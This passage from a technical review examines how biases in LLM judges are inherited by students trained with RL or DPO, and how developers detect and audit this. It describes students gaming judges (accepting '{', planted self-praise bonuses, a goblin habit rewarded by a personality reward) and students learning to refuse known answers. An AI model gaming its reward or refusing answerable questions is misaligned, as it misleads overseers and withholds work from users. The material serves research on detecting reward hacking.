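| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Student's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's ordinary accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to whether students would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers had built it from. Students exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

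In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that their ranking by exposure differed from their ranking by either the judge's rate or the student's rate. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained student solved once or twice in eight attempts. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

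$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems, the judges that students could exploit accepted about 20% of answers early in training, which gives each accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives an advantage of 0.7. A false acceptance therefore changes the student much more on hard problems, where right answers are rare.

Removing the most exposed flaw may not help for long. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern the student had exploited before. The student then exploited another one, starting only 10 steps later than it originally had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exposure also does little to predict what happens after the first exploitation. In several runs, a pattern with lower exposure later became dominant because the judge accepted it more often.

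The check needed about 4,000 answers from the student (5% of the number in one training run) and tests of each pattern on 471 problems. It covers only patterns the developer has thought to look for, and the evidence for it comes from one small student with artificially raised rates. Newer judges have some of the same flaws. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

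Lyu and colleagues didn't test ratings or preferences for qualities such as length. If the same reasoning applies, a preference for longer answers should have high exposure without any added data, because the student's answers to a prompt already vary in length and the judge can reward the longer ones from the first step. The emission and absorption measures described earlier, which similarly pair the judge's leaning with the student's susceptibility, predicted the transfer of animal preferences poorly.

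## What can be checked in the student during and after training?

A student's answers can reveal flaws in the judge that nobody thought to check for. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a habit ChatGPT had developed of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

### From a strange word to a reward

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, though no evaluation score had collapsed and no training metric had spiked. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but OpenAI returned to it after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

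It then looked for the source of the mentions. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. By these figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. This linked the mentions to the personality but not yet to its reward, because the Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and could have caused them itself.

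To test the rewards, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Because the outputs were matched by task, the result can't be explained by some tasks tending to produce both creatures and high rewards. It doesn't show that the word itself earned the reward, since an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout. The student learns the word either way, because the reward covers the whole answer. But a developer who wants to repair the reward needs to know whether the word itself raised the score, and could find out by replacing the creature and scoring the answer again.

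Finally, OpenAI tracked the mentions over training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The habit also spread through fine-tuning data, because developers reuse model outputs there. GPT-5.5's data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

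OpenAI does not describe the reward as a numeric rating, so the case shows how a reward led to a habit and one way to trace it back, but it is not evidence about quirks of rating scales. The habit was also unusually easy to trace, because "goblin" is a rare word that a script can count. A slightly more confident tone would be much harder to trace.

### Dating the change while training runs

OpenAI worked backwards from released models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect a distortion from the training logs. They write the judge's score as

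$$J=q+B+\varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A developer observes only $J$, which can keep rising when $B$ grows and $q$ falls.

The researchers planted a bias they could measure, to create cases with a known answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and a second copy of it added 0.5 whenever it found one chosen feature: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained the student, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. The student exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

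Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried twelve pairs and used the most common result. On each task, exploitation began earlier for features that had correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps. This is plausible because training would then reinforce the feature together with the quality, but the finding is based on three runs per task.

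The detector is a language model agent that has only what a developer would have: the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total score. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that may have become more common, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to increase sharply.

| Task and planted feature | Start of exploitation, with range over thresholds | Agent's estimate |
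|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Medical, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

The agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the layout run, where the starting point is uncertain. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on which model it used. Simpler monitors that checked each step in isolation missed three of the six cases, probably because a single self-praising answer looks odd only when compared with earlier answers.

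These six runs all contained exploitation, so the results measure how well the agent identifies when it occurred, not how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A single planted feature with a fixed bonus is also easier to find than the mix of small quirks in an ordinary judge.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured a similar divergence without planting anything. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics, changing only the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from different companies checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The *exploitation rate* is the rubric-weighted share of these new passes that all three models rejected.

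With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the student trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward did not reflect this decline, since it peaked at or near the end of every run.

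Three extra judges at every checkpoint are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs only the student. They put the rubric in the student's prompt, had it write answers, and computed the average log-probability per token of those answers twice:

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

The difference, $\Delta$, is normally negative and approaches zero as the student learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric. In all four runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the three models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer can use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what went wrong. The researchers trained only one student per setting, so they can't say how much these curves vary between runs.

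### Comparing finished students

Once training is over, a developer can test for an inherited distortion in several ways, some of which researchers have tried:

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Compare the student before and after training, category by category | Tried |
| Train two students that differ only in the judge | Tried |
| Train two students that differ only in the wording of the scale | Proposal |
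| Regress the student's implicit DPO reward on answer length | Tried, on students trained with human labels |
| Regress it on the levels of the judge's scale | Proposal |

Comparing a student only before and after training can hide the harm done by a scoring bias. In Wang and colleagues' medical runs, the student scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 43.2 after training with a bonus for blessings, an apparent small improvement. But a student trained without the bonus scored 47.4, so the bias apparently reduced the gain by about four points.

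Overall accuracy can also hide a change that affects one kind of question. Suppose 4% of test questions are in one category and the student's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 10%. Overall accuracy drops by 3.2 points, and a gain of 3.3 points on the other questions cancels the loss. The students that refused to name former capitals are a real example. Yue and Vance found that students trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections. The totals are almost the same, although the first group refused to name far more of the capitals.

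Yue and Vance therefore recommend breaking refusals down by kind of question. A normal test set may be too small for this. Theirs contained only five suitable questions of the form "In what country is X?", and they needed 2,569 new questions to confirm that students had stopped answering this kind too. When there is no obvious category to check, the judge's scores can be used to decide where to look. Yue and Vance ranked the answers each student had known before training by how likely its judge was to reject them. Students refused more often in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth, and this gap was 26 percentage points larger than for students trained with random rejections.

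Language models can also propose the categories. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups prompts by topic and collects a model's answers before and after a change. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference. Another then scores new answers by how well they fit the description, with no label showing which version wrote them. The method keeps a description only if the scores separate the two versions after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. Pope and colleagues gave a model 36 different personas through its prompt, and the method recovered the persona in every run. A persona changes a model much more than most judges' quirks would.

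Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested similar methods on 1,000 real user prompts. The methods found an undocumented rise in tables between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had grown from 0.7% to 13.9%. But they missed the main change in a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman, an assumption that almost never showed in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues advise against relying on these methods alone for a safety audit.

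The statistical analysis can also create a false change. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examines how training alters the way models judge claims from different kinds of people. Rescaling the starting model's bias to allow for the trained model's better discrimination made a person's job appear to have an effect of 0.069, when the raw change was only 0.011. The paper recommends reporting raw changes and including details that shouldn't matter, because models' reactions to them also drift during training. It also recommends a positive control, a test the model should pass if the method works. Five of the eleven models tested failed one of the paper's preliminary checks.

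### Training students in pairs

Two students with the same starting weights, prompts and settings but different judges share most of this drift, as the animal-preference experiments showed. Yue and Vance compared such students using pairs of judges. When one judge rejected a right answer that the other accepted, the first judge's student refused that answer more often on new questions in 43 of 44 pairs. Comparing two judges can't reveal a bias they share, so an exact reward is a better control where one exists. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared students trained with a lenient, flawed checker to students trained on the exact reward, and the flawed checker lowered the true reward in every replication.

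None of these studies trained paired students to test the wording of a scale, but the design is simple. One judge would rate the same answers twice, for example with the best level first and then with the best level last, and each set of ratings would train its own students. The developer should first count how many preference pairs change, since students can't differ systematically if the labels are identical. Each wording needs several students to separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs. A third set of students, trained on ratings from a second run of the judge with the first wording, would show how much of the difference comes from the judge's noise.

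Such an experiment must be able to detect small effects. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers gave a reward model a preference for certain responses to documents containing a trigger. The reward model's bias was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the trained student's was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as much. The paper attributes this weakening to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In DPO, by contrast, length grew well beyond the preference in the labels, so no single ratio predicts how much of a bias a student will take on.

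### Reading a DPO student's implicit reward

A student trained with DPO also carries a record of what it learned to prefer. If the student gives an answer the probability $p$, and the reference model gives it $q$, the answer's *implicit reward* is

$$u=\beta\log\frac{p}{q}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, an answer with a log-probability of −180 under the student and −200 under the reference has an implicit reward of 2. In theory, $u$ equals the reward the student has learned, minus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels between answers to the same prompt, so a regression on length should give each prompt $x$ its own constant $a_x$:

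$$u=a_x+b\cdot\text{length}+\text{error}$$

In 2024, Park and colleagues ran a simpler version, without separate constants, on their students trained with human preferences. Length explained little or none of the variation in implicit reward on the training pairs, but 30% to 46% on answers the students had written themselves, so checking only the training pairs would not have revealed the problem.

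The high figures may partly reflect how the measure works. When a student writes its own answer, each token is on average somewhat more likely under the student than under the reference. These differences add up, so longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the student has learned only to spell words differently. If the student's log-probability is higher by 0.05 per token and $\beta=0.1$, another 200 tokens add 1 to the implicit reward. A fairer test would score one fixed set of answers with two students, one of them trained on pairs of equal length, and compare the two values of $b$.

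The same regression could show whether a student has taken on the uneven steps of a judge's scale. The developer would add a human score $h$ and a separate constant $d_s$ for each rating $s$ that the judge can give:

$$u=a_x+b\cdot\text{length}+c\,h+d_s+\text{error}$$

If $d_8$ is far above $d_7$ but $d_7$ is barely above $d_6$, the student separates answers at a step that the human scores don't explain. A weakness of this proposed check is that human scores are noisy. The judge's rating will pick up real quality that they miss, so the constants will rise with the rating even if the judge is perfect. An uneven pattern is therefore more informative than a rise alone. It should be clearest in students trained with margins, because plain DPO doesn't use the size of the steps.

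### When the auditor resembles the judge

Many of these checks need someone to grade the student's answers, and the cheapest grader is another language model. If that model shares the training judge's biases, it can score a distortion as an improvement. In Wang and colleagues' notation, suppose training lowers quality $q$ by 0.1 and raises the bias term $B$ by 0.4. A grader with half the judge's bias will report a change of −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1.

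Something like this may have happened with Wang and colleagues' self-praising student. Its score fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, but barely changed on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, going from 10.3 to 10.5. The student trained without the bonus scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard. They suspect that the evaluator favored the same patterns as the biased judge, though differences of one or two points on Arena-Hard could also be chance.

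In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, verbosity ratings correlated with length at 0.87 for model judges and 0.44 for people. This suggests that an audit by such judges would tend to treat any longer answer as wordier. The three judges came from different companies and none rated its own company's models, so favouritism can't explain the difference. But part of the gap is noise in the human ratings, which makes it weaker evidence of a bias peculiar to judges than it first appears. The human averages had a reliability of only 0.31, and the standard correction for this raises their correlation to 0.44/√0.31, or 0.79.

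The result of a check can depend as much on the question the judges are asked as on which judges are used. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare the medical student trained with GPT-OSS-120B against its starting model. With the rubric, the three models preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%, and rated the trained student as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, so an audit with the same rubric would have missed most of what had got worse.

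Some checks don't need a judge. A developer can use a script to count words, tables or mentions of goblins, and can check facts against an answer key. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) compares a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. Its measure correlated at up to 0.84 with changes in bias on outside benchmarks when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. For qualities that no script or key can measure, such as whether a longer answer is more useful, a developer still needs people to rate a sample of answers without knowing which student wrote them.
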